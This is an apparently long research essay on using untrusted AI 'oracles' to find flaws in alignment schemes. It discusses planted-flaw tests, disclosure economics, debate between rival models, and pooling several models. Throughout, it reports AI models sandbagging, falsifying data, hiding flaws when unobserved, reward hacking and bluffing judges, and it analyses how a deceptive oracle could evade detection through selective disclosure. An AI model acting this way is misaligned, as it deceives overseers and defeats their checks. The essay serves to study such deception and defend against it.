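3. To measure explanation, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.
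4. The researchers compare the quality of the answers that the two methods kept.

If a model picks better answers by recognizing flaws than by describing them, it can tell that some answers are flawed without being able to explain the flaw to a person. Saunders and colleagues found this gap on summaries, and it stayed about the same size from their weakest model to their strongest.

They also used tasks that a program can mark. The gap appeared on 3-SAT, where the model has to make every clause of a logical formula true and critiques an answer by naming a false clause. It reversed on two other tasks, where choosing answers by critique gave better results than choosing them by rating. One was adding six-digit numbers, where the model critiques a sum by naming a wrong digit. The other was RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, where the model critiques a wrong answer by naming it and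 correcting it.

The way Saunders and colleagues measured explanation may have contributed to this reversal. A model could offer a low-confidence critique, and the program would discard it if it was wrong. The model's yes-or-no ratings were not filtered this way. They expected this advantage for critiques to be small for large models. On RACE, the models were almost perfect at criticising wrong answers, but less reliable at identifying which answers were wrong.

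OpenAI's summary of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), concludes that models know about some problems they "can't or don't articulate". The experiment can't distinguish between the two, but nothing in it suggests concealment. The models learned by imitating people who were trying to write good critiques. A model can also recognise a weak answer from clues that have little to do with the answer's content. Saunders and colleagues suggest it might identify the writer by style and guess that this writer tends to make mistakes.

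The absence of a gap wouldn't prove that a model is open either. An oracle hiding a flaw could leave it out of its critique and also answer "no" when asked whether there was one. It would then seem as bad at recognizing flaws as at explaining them, so there would be no gap. The method is still useful for finding flaws that an honest model struggles to express.

These models date from 2022, so the size of their gaps is weak evidence about current models. More recently, on a different task, Shenoy and colleagues also measured the two abilities separately. They gave their records of sabotaged and honest research to AI auditors as well as to people. The AIs rated how likely each project was to have been sabotaged, then named the suspected flaws. At separating sabotaged from honest projects, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.74 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.73, against 0.59 for people and 0.5 for guessing.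 But Astra fully identified only 26% of the planted flaws, and Fable 32%.

These figures show that an AI can be right that something is wrong with a piece of research and still leave most of the flaws unnamed. They aren't a gap in the sense of Saunders and colleagues, though. The 12 sabotaged projects contained 33 planted flaws, so an auditor could become suspicious of a project after noticing one flaw and still miss the others.

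It therefore makes sense to ask an oracle separately for the probability that the scheme is flawed and for a witness if there is one. A high probability without a witness, like any other report without one, isn't a reason to drop the scheme, but it may be a reason to keep looking.

### Planting known flaws

Researchers can measure how often an oracle reports flaws by including schemes with known flaws among its questions, without saying which they are. For example, they could change the vault scheme with 10,000 inspections so that the inspectors only watch the camera video. The altered scheme would be flawed because the human simulator would pass its test.

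If the oracle reports the planted flaws in 40 of 50 such schemes, its estimated detection rate is 80%. With only 50 schemes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the oracle then reports no flaw in a real scheme, the chance that the scheme has one would be between about 10% and 25%. This assumes, as before, that half of all schemes are flawed and that the oracle doesn't invent flaws. Researchers could check the second assumption by adding schemes they have good reason to think are sound.

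The test quickly catches an oracle that hides every flaw. An honest oracle that detects 80% of flaws would miss ten planted flaws in a row about once in ten million trials, if its misses are independent.

A single missed flaw is weak evidence of sandbagging, because planted flaws can be very hard to find. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* describes a benchmark of nine machine learning projects with sabotaged versions. Neither leading AI models nor people with AI help caught the sabotage reliably. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, three to six people audited each project, but for 16 of the 33 planted flaws, no human auditor even partly identified the flaw. Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the intended flaw. Readers found it 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques.

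The estimate applies to real schemes only if the oracle is as likely to report a planted flaw as a real one. This condition can fail even if the oracle is honest. People can plant only the kinds of flaw they already understand, while the most valuable counterexample may be of a kind nobody has thought of. The oracle may also have read about a well-known flaw during training. Researchers can reduce the second problem by using schemes with counterexamples that they found themselves and haven't published.

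The estimate can be much less accurate if the oracle treats test cases differently. Suppose it can find 80% of flaws but reports them only when it thinks the scheme is a test. If it recognizes 90% of the planted schemes as tests, the measured detection rate is 72%. If it mistakes only 10% of real schemes for tests, its detection rate across real schemes is 8%. When it reports no flaw in a real scheme, the researchers would put the chance of a flaw at 22%, when it is really 48%.

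The estimate works as long as the oracle can't tell the planted schemes from the real ones, even if it suspects that some are tests. If it believed that half of the planted schemes and half of the real ones were tests, it would report 40% of the flaws in each group, and the estimate would be right.

Current models have some ability to tell tests from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research in simulated work at an AI company. It also reports that two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell records of these simulations from records of real coding work. When the models were free to reason before acting, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test without prompting in 36.3% of cases, and the Opus version did so in 17.1%. The simulations didn't involve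 judging alignment schemes, but a scheme with a planted flaw might also look artificial to an oracle that has seen many real ones.

A model told to hide a goal can disclose much less when it believes it is not being tested. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K2.6, a model with publicly available weights, the role of a salesperson and told it to conceal that it cared only about sales. When a customer asked about drawbacks, it withheld important ones in 3% of conversations. When a memo said that monitoring was off, the rate rose only to 11%, because the model usually suspected a trick. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that made the memo believable, it withheld important drawbacks in 90% of conversations.

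The same model, again instructed to hide a goal, also sandbagged. It deliberately did badly on 43% of data-analysis questions that came with a note calling them a test of dangerous capabilities, and on none of the questions without the note. The questions were otherwise ordinary ones that it could attempt honestly, so the difference suggests that it chose to do badly rather than being unable to do better.

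Researchers could use this kind of comparison on an oracle by asking about the same flawed schemes under different descriptions. If the oracle finds a flaw when the scheme seems unimportant but repeatedly misses it when people seem ready to adopt the scheme, the misses would be hard to explain by inability. Unchanged answers wouldn't prove honesty, however. Haroen and colleagues stress that their method can reveal a hidden tendency but can't rule one out, since the model might not believe what it has been told or might have too little to gain.

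Tests on deliberately dishonest models have a similar limit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch models trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either of the two harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did, so the result is only weak evidence about models that try to hide their sabotage.

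### What current models do

In most of the examples so far, people planted flaws or told a model to misbehave. Researchers have also looked for withholding by models that weren't told to do it.

In 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported tests of "covert actions", which it defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found such behaviour in several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. According to Apollo Research, the rates across 26 test environments were 13% for o3 and 8.7% for o4-mini. Training against covert actions reduced these to 0.4% and 0.3%, though some rare, serious cases remained. The researchers built the environments to bring out this behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

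Tests of sabotage in safety research have found less. Souly and colleagues gave four models work such as generating training data, summarising experiments and choosing monitors for AI systems, with opportunities to do each job badly. An AI grader flagged some runs, but human reviewers found only false alarms in the sample they checked. The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused tasks instead, for example when the research aimed to reduce a model's autonomy. A refusal harms researchers much less than a false "no flaw found", because after a refusal they know no search took place and can ask someone else.

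Souly and colleagues note that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident it won't be caught. Shenoy and colleagues, citing Kirk and colleagues (2026), write that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own. They add, citing OpenAI, that some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

The OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra reports two outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute found no unprompted sabotage of safety research by Astra and very few refusals. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated a false claim to a person or failed to correct one it had made earlier. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models,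 Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

The fall from 36% to 0.17% is large, but Apollo doesn't consider the low rate substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Its testers had three days, and Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Even a true rate of 0.17% could matter if the rare cases were the important ones, because an oracle might examine thousands of schemes and researchers will seriously consider adopting only a few.

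Deliberate underperformance might well go unnoticed too. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's statement in the system card that it probably couldn't catch Astra sandbagging covertly. It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as being very worried that Astra is holding back on safety tasks it doesn't like. This is a worry rather than a measured result. The British tests found no sabotage, but they looked for a narrow range of behaviour.

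Much of the silence researchers encounter today probably has more ordinary causes. Ryan Greenblatt describes his experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). When a model had cheated on a long, difficult task, models that continued the work often didn't mention it, even to a user who would obviously want to know. AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them to look for it and what kind to expect. Yet when Greenblatt asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it hadn't.

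Greenblatt doesn't think this is intentional sabotage. He suspects that training rewards models for appearing to succeed on work that is hard to check, and that habits such as downplaying problems carry over to other tasks. He found that models barely seemed to try on conceptual work whose quality can't be tested by a program. These are one researcher's impressions, and he notes that the way he uses the models probably brings out such problems. He thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be much rarer within a year.

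Searching for counterexamples to alignment schemes is conceptual work that is hard to check, so when a model like those Greenblatt describes reports no flaw, it may have barely looked. Specific questions could help. Asking whether a human simulator would pass a scheme's test gives the oracle less room to overlook a flaw than asking whether the scheme has any problems, but researchers must already suspect the flaw to ask about it.

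### True objections to one scheme, silence about another

An oracle that reports only real flaws can still steer a decision by choosing which ones to report. This is called selective disclosure, and it can work even if the oracle's overall record is good.

Suppose researchers are comparing ten schemes, five of which are flawed. The oracle reports real flaws in four of these, each with a witness, and reports no serious flaw in the other six schemes. An honest oracle that detects 80% of flawed schemes would produce the same record on average. One of the six remaining schemes is flawed, so researchers who picked one of them at random would have a 17% chance of adopting a flawed scheme.

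But researchers would normally choose the scheme that looks best, and the oracle can influence that choice with true remarks about minor weaknesses. It could correctly say that the vault scheme's 10,000 inspections are expensive, that a reporter with very rare errors could still pass, and that the researchers would have to repeat the whole test whenever the vault changed. If it makes similar true objections to all five sound schemes and none to the flawed one, the researchers may well choose the flawed one. In the worst case, this raises the chance of adopting a flawed scheme from 17% to 100%.

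Planted flaws wouldn't reveal this. The oracle could report 80% of them and 80% of the flaws in the real schemes, so the estimated detection rate would be right. The 17% would also be correct as an average over the six schemes, but it wouldn't apply to the scheme the researchers chose, because the oracle had influenced the choice.

To limit the oracle's influence, the researchers can ask for the same information about every scheme, such as its cost and its three most serious weaknesses, so that a scheme doesn't look better because the oracle said less about it. The oracle could still list three trivial weaknesses of the scheme it favours, but a reviewer who knows the field might notice that a more obvious one is missing. The researchers can also fix their criteria before they see any reports, and separate fatal flaws from inconveniences. If they can't otherwise choose between the surviving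 schemes, they could pick one at random, which keeps the chance of choosing a flawed scheme at 17% in the example. A random choice ignores whatever the researchers know about the schemes themselves, but it is still safer than relying on the oracle's ranking.

Hiding which schemes are rivals might also help, since an oracle that doesn't know which schemes the researchers will compare has less to gain from withholding a counterexample. But a capable oracle could probably guess which schemes people take seriously.

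### When silence gives a sender away

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, each explain why someone who can't lie but can keep quiet may be unable to hide bad news.

In a simple model, each seller has a product whose quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so every seller with a product above 50 would do better by proving its quality. Once those sellers do so, buyers infer that an unproven product is between 0 and 50 and pay only 25 for it. Sellers above 25 then prove their quality, followed by those above 12.5. This continues until only a seller whose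 product has a quality of 0 has nothing to gain by proving it. Buyers can therefore treat silence as a sign of the worst quality.

The argument fails if some sellers have no evidence. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considers a company manager who may or may not have received information, and investors who can't tell which. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one who has nothing to report.

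In the example with sellers, let $q$ be the share who know their product's quality. The others can't prove anything, and their products are worth 50 on average. Informed sellers stay silent if their quality is below a cutoff $x$, which equals the price that buyers pay for an unproven product:

$$x=\frac{(1-q)\cdot 50+q\cdot\frac{x}{100}\cdot\frac{x}{2}}{(1-q)+q\cdot\frac{x}{100}}.$$

The cutoff is about 41 if half of the sellers are informed, 24 if 90% are, and 9 if 99% are. So even when almost all sellers have evidence, those with the worst products can still pass for the few who have none.

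These papers are about markets, so applying them to oracles is an inference. An oracle trying to get a scheme adopted is like a seller, and a real counterexample is like bad news about the product. Researchers usually can't tell whether the oracle has one, and an oracle that found nothing can't prove it. As in the situation Dye describes, a dishonest oracle can therefore pass for an honest one that searched without success.

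A planted flaw comes closer to the case Grossman and Milgrom describe. If the oracle has reported a certain kind of flaw many times, researchers have good reason to think it could find another, so its silence about an equally simple case looks suspicious. For a real scheme, they could ask for a record of the search that lists every situation the oracle tried and why the scheme survived it. A reviewer could check some of the entries, and a short or careless list would show that the oracle hadn't looked hard. A detailed record would be good evidence of effort, but the oracle could still search honestly and leave out the one situation that broke the scheme.

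The market argument also relies on everyone knowing what the seller wants. Researchers don't know which schemes an untrusted oracle favours. If it wanted a scheme dropped and couldn't get a false report past them, it would report any real flaw it found, so its silence would be as reassuring as an honest oracle's. If it wanted the scheme adopted, its silence would be very weak evidence that the scheme is sound. An opposing model with a known interest in finding flaws could make silence more informative, if researchers can give a model that interest.

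Buyers in the market example protect themselves by assuming the worst about anything a seller doesn't prove. Researchers do the same if they require a successful argument that a scheme is safe before they adopt it. An oracle would then gain nothing by withholding a counterexample unless it could also supply convincing evidence of safety. Buyers lose little by being this strict, because a seller with a good product can easily prove its quality, but researchers could end up rejecting a sound alignment scheme because it may have no such proof.

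## A second model that contests the reported counterexample

Researchers who receive a counterexample from an untrusted oracle can have a second model, the rival, contest it before they act on it. The oracle describes the counterexample and gives its evidence. The rival then attacks the report or defends the scheme, and a judge decides whether the counterexample is valid. The judge can be a person or a weaker model that the researchers have more reason to trust. In some versions, the two models reply to each other for several rounds. The rival may have to object or may be free to agree with the oracle.

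### Why opposed interests should help

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between self-interested advisers brings out all the relevant facts. They assumed that the advisers provide verifiable information. A decision maker who understands the subject and knows what each adviser wants may not need competition. For example, a buyer can treat a seller's silence as bad news. Competition is not generally enough for a decision maker who lacks this knowledge, but it can reduce or even remove the need for that knowledge if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

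This last result is the attractive one for researchers who don't know what their oracle wants. According to the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, the condition is that some adviser must want the truth known, whatever it is. If the oracle wants a scheme dropped and the rival wants it kept, the oracle will want the judge to know when the counterexample is real, and the rival will want the judge to know when it is false.

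An oracle can lie. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, studied two opposed advisers who both know the truth and can misreport it, with a penalty that depends on how far the report is from the truth. In some equilibria the decision maker learns everything, but Vaccari considers these implausible. The published version, Vaccari (2023), notes that a decision maker can rely on such advisers when the penalty for misreporting is high enough to deter it. Asking an oracle for a witness likewise makes lying harder, but only about the parts of a counterexample that can have a witness.

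Adding an opponent can backfire even if nobody can lie. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) considers advisers who may or may not have evidence, and who pay a cost either to disclose it or to conceal it. With no cost, a second adviser doesn't change what the first one discloses. When disclosure has a cost, each adviser discloses less if there is another.

Suppose an oracle wants a scheme dropped and has moderate evidence of a flaw that would take a lot of work to write up. If it stays silent, the researchers will think better of the scheme than it does. But it expects the rival's evidence to move them towards its own, more doubtful view, so it has less to lose by staying silent than if it were the only adviser. Kartik and colleagues show that the information lost this way can outweigh what the second adviser contributes, even when the two have opposite interests.

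If concealment carries a penalty instead, each adviser discloses more when there is a second adviser. Researchers could impose such a penalty on an oracle that fails to report planted flaws. Demanding a full witness makes disclosure harder, so it may discourage some true reports along with the false ones.

### What a rival needs in order to expose a false report

To expose a flawed report, a rival model must aim to get it rejected, find the error, and explain the error so that the judge understands. A rival with the same hidden goal as the oracle might lose on purpose. Another rival might miss the error because it has the same blind spots as the oracle, or detect that there is an error without being able to locate it, which is the problem that prover-estimator debate is meant to solve. Or it might find the error and give a correct explanation that the judge can't follow.

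If a rival that tries to win finds the error in 80% of false reports and gets the judge to see it in 70% of those, it exposes 56% of all false reports (0.8 × 0.7). But a rival that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a report is rewarded just as much for getting a true one rejected. Suppose that half of all reports are true, and that a judge working alone accepts 90% of the true reports and 60% of the false ones, because the oracle submits only its most persuasive fabrications. The table shows the results if the rival exposes 56% of the false reports but also persuades the judge to reject some true ones it would otherwise accept.

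| True reports that the rival defeats | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | Chance that an accepted report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival takes part | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 72% | 26% | 73% |
| 56% | 40% | 26% | 60% |
| 80% | 18% | 26% | 41% |

So an accepted report becomes more trustworthy only if the rival defeats false reports more often than true ones. The numbers are invented, but this is the right comparison to look for in experiments.

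### Critics that may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic choose its side. A model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, as critic, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the baseline, called consultancy, the judge heard only the proposer. The problems were 976 programming competition tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

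The experiment used five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings. In the other two, the changes were +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance. Where the critic helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before, as it should with a useful rival.

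In the successful pairings, unlike the others, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B, one of the unsuccessful judges, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it did so in only 16–31%, and otherwise summarised the arguments as if they were testimony. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis, since they had only five pairings and the same two pairings failed both conditions.

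In the successful pairings, the judge's final accuracy was within three points of the critic's. This is good if the critic is honest. The experiment didn't test whether a dishonest critic could do harm, because nobody had trained or told these critics to mislead. When they were wrong, they had mostly approved a bad answer rather than invented a flaw. After one independent critique, further rounds of argument gave the judge almost no additional benefit.

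### Critics that profit from invented flaws

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a critic to win debates against a solver. They were studying reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model learns from an AI judge's verdicts. Such a model often learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. In each debate, the solver answered a hard mathematics problem, the critic objected, and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight separate verdicts on the answer. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles.

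A solver trained without a critic learned to cheat. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, and eventually so did the solver's answers. With a critic, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy not falling after that peak.

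These experiments are most relevant to an untrusted oracle if we compare the oracle to the critic. The solution then corresponds to the alignment scheme, and the critic's objection corresponds to the reported counterexample. The critic earns reward for a convincing objection whether or not the solution has a flaw, and a misaligned oracle might likewise earn reward for a convincing counterexample even if the scheme has no flaw.

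Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and told that misleading the judge was a failure. Its reward had overridden its instructions. A judge can therefore infer very little from the mere fact that such a critic objects.

The critic became much worse when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The critic then mainly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the question, and it easily swayed the judge.

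To fix this, they let the solver reply, as the rival does when it defends a scheme against an oracle. The judge went back to looking at mathematical details, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. In early tests with the stronger judge, a reply had brought no advantage. Replies thus seem to matter most when the judge can't check an objection alone, which would explain why the extra rounds added nothing in the work by Elasky and colleagues. In the debates, solvers replied to bluffs with accusations and text in capital letters.

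Kenton and colleagues also tested debaters prompted to mislead. In one test, they prompted the solver to give a wrong final answer, but training overrode the prompt and the solver became about as accurate as one with an ordinary prompt. In another, with the weakened judge, they also told the critic to argue for whichever verdict was false, which meant inventing errors in correct solutions and defending incorrect ones. This critic made up arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge believed them. The judge's verdicts were therefore less accurate than with an ordinary critic, but the solver still learned to solve problems about as well.

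That last result would reassure someone training a good solver, because thousands of rewards can teach the right lesson even if many are wrong. It is less reassuring for researchers assessing a single counterexample, who need that particular verdict to be right. The paper describes an instruction to mislead as a fairly mild test and leaves models that have learned bad goals to future work.

A rival model may well correctly identify a report as false and still fail to get this across. In a further experiment, the researchers trained critics using the correct answers. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was right learned to do so accurately, but one that had to convince the judge of the truth improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

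All these debates depended on limiting the critic to 50 to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and they cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which critics did so with spurious objections. But they admit that a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. 150 words also leave little room to argue all four parts of an alignment counterexample.

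### People as judges

The judges in those two experiments were language models. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In a debate, two copies of the model defended opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question them. In a consultancy, one copy defended an answer that was wrong half the time.

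Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The advantage of debate was large for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

One comparison within these results comes close to the case of a lone deceptive oracle. In 140 sessions, a participant began with the right answer and a consultant argued for the wrong one. The participant switched to the wrong answer in 51% of them. In the debates, a second debater rebutted the argument for the wrong answer, and only 12% to 20% of participants who had started out right switched, depending on how confident they had been. Consultancy seems a suitable baseline for judging an untrusted oracle, although some researchers consider it unfairly weak because the consultant had to argue for whichever side it drew.

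Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, present the main evidence on the other side. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches in a manipulative style, so that it kept returning to the facts it had presented at the start, used far more words than it needed, relied on a logical fallacy, or put its points in professional jargon. Each of 369 people read one debate, with or without such a rewrite, and said who they thought was guilty.

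The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). All four styles seemed to work about equally well, but none had a statistically significant effect alone. Oddly, the shift came entirely from debates in which the second speaker was manipulative. People chose the first speaker's suspect 71% of the time in unmanipulated debates, 67% when the first speaker was manipulative, and 50% when the second speaker was. However, only 72 people judged unmanipulated debates, so the 71% could easily be several points too high.

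The way the debates were selected affects how much this should worry a defender of debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved the verdict of at least one of six language models in the intended direction and moved none the other way. An average debater wouldn't be that persuasive, but an oracle that drafts many reports and submits the most convincing one would be selecting in the same way.

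A stronger objection is that the other side had no chance to respond to the manipulation. The researchers left its speeches as they were in the original debate, so it couldn't point out a fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. The experiment shows that style sways people who read both sides, but not that it would still sway them if the opponent could expose it. The study also had no group that read only one side, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse without a debate.

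Exposing the manipulation might not have helped much. The 30% of participants who could tell which side was manipulative chose its suspect less often (48%, compared with 63% for the others), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Participants did better when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63%, compared with 41%), but each story used only one speaking order, so the difference may be due to the stories themselves.

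The participants' explanations are more encouraging. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. High-heel marks in the carpet point to the thief, while an innocent colonel wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 people who explained their verdict by physical evidence such as the heel marks, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those 16 thought the colonel had a good opportunity to hide the necklace. Nobody assigned people to one kind of reasoning, and in another story physical evidence made no such difference. Still, the suit is the sort of detail that makes a false counterexample persuasive, while the heel marks are closer to a witness to a real one.

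### How closely these tasks resemble judging a counterexample

| Study | Could the judge have checked the answer alone? | What established the right answer | Likeness to judging an alignment counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasky and colleagues | Sometimes. Judges could solve 52–65% of the programming tasks and 13–29% of the puzzles. | Test cases and hidden solutions | Close for a flaw with a witness, such as an input that breaks a program. The critic had no reason to lie. |
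| Kenton and colleagues | Often. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems, but probably few once weakened. | Reference answers | Close in its incentives, since the critic gains from invented flaws. The questions are much crisper. |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sometimes. People were right 61–63% of the time before any help. | Expert labels based on journal articles | People weigh evidence on a disputed claim, but science had already settled it. |
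| Liu and colleagues | No. People read the debate and not the story. | The story's published solution | Close to a dispute about plausibility, since both sides explain the same facts. The debaters could not invent evidence. |

These tasks all have known answers, because the researchers needed them to score the judge. The clearest gains came from programs and puzzles, where a judge can confirm an objection by checking a particular input or square. Reviewers of an alignment scheme would need the least help in such cases.

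Researchers could test this more closely by collecting unpublished real counterexamples, mixing them with false ones written against schemes they have good reason to think sound, and letting a rival model contest them all. They could then measure how often the rival defeats the false reports and the true ones.

### One exchange about the vault

Suppose an oracle tries to get researchers to drop the vault scheme with its 10,000 inspections. It starts by falsely reporting that the inspectors judge each plan from the camera video. The rival model quotes the scheme's text, and a judge with no knowledge of machine learning can compare the quote with the report and reject the report.

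The oracle now tries something better. It describes a reporter that simply answers "safe" every time. If the diamond is stolen in only one plan out of 20,000, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 plans contains no theft is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 61\%,$$

and the useless reporter then passes without a mistake. The rival checks the sum and finds it correct. It replies that the scheme promises only to keep out reporters that are wrong about a substantial share of plans, such as one in a thousand, and this one is wrong about far fewer. The judge can settle that too, by reading the promise. As a counterexample to the scheme as written, the report fails.

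But the oracle can fairly answer that the researchers wanted to know about thefts, and a reporter that misses every theft is useless to them, however rare thefts are. The rival suggests adding 1,000 staged thefts to the test, so that this reporter would fail it. This would improve the scheme, even though the oracle that reported the counterexample wanted the scheme abandoned.

The oracle objects that people can stage only the tricks they know. A reporter might recognise all of those and still call the diamond safe when the vault AI finds a new trick. The rival says that a reporter trained on many kinds of theft would probably recognise unfamiliar ones as well. Neither can settle this with a quotation or a calculation. The judge has to guess how often new tricks will turn up and how a trained reporter would respond, so the more fluent debater may have the advantage.

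The researchers can limit the damage by asking for separate verdicts on what the scheme says, whether the calculation is right, and how plausible the remaining story is. With a single verdict, they might overlook the false claim about the camera because the story about new tricks is good, or reject sound arithmetic because of that false claim.

The same difficulty arises when the oracle's counterexample is correct. If a scheme really did rely on the video, a rival model could defend the scheme by conceding everything checkable in the human simulator counterexample and disputing only whether training would produce such a reporter. Whether the judge kept the flawed scheme would then depend largely on what the judge already believed about how AI systems learn.

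## Several models that search for flaws separately

A rival model can contest a counterexample that an oracle reports, but it has nothing to contest if the oracle reports none. Researchers can address this by asking several models for a counterexample to the same scheme, without showing any model the others' answers. If one model hides a flaw, another may still report it.

Searching with several models separately works because one valid counterexample refutes a scheme. A flaw stays hidden only if every model misses or withholds it. One capable and honest model is enough, and the researchers don't have to know which one it is, since they can check the counterexample it supplies.

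Pooling protects much less against fabrication. One dishonest model among five can put a false counterexample in front of the reviewers, and the other four don't refute it by reporting nothing, because they might have missed a real flaw. Ignoring any flaw that only one model reports would stop a lone fabricator, but it would also discard a real flaw that one model found and the other four missed or hid, which is what the pool is meant to catch. It makes more sense to judge each report by its evidence, however many models made it.

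### A blind spot that all the models share

Suppose that every model is honest and misses 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, two models both miss 4% of flaws (0.2 × 0.2). But models can miss a flaw for a common reason, such as similar training data. Suppose that 10% of flaws lie in a shared blind spot, where no model ever finds them. Each model still misses 20% overall, so it misses one in nine of the remaining flaws, and $k$ models all miss

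$$0.1+0.9\times\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{k}.$$

For two models this is about 11%, and no number of further models can bring it below 10%.

The 11% could also arise without such a floor, if flaws range smoothly from easy to hard. If a flaw at position $u$ on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) escapes each model with probability $u^4$, one model again misses 20% and two both miss 11%. But the share that all $k$ models miss is then $1/(4k+1)$, which keeps falling toward zero as $k$ grows.

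| Number of models | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a 10% shared blind spot | All miss, if flaws range from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% | 2.4% |

If half of all schemes are flawed and five models report no flaws in a scheme, the chance that it is flawed would be about 1 in 3,000 if the models missed flaws independently, but is 1 in 11 with the shared blind spot.

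Comparing the models' findings doesn't reveal the blind spot. Researchers could estimate the number of flaws the way ecologists estimate how many animals live in a wood, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If there are 100 flaws, ten of them in the blind spot, and two models each find 80 of the other 90, about 71 flaws will be on both lists. The second model will have found 89% of the first model's flaws, which suggests that it found 89% of all flaws and that there are about 90. This estimate leaves out the ten in the blind spot.

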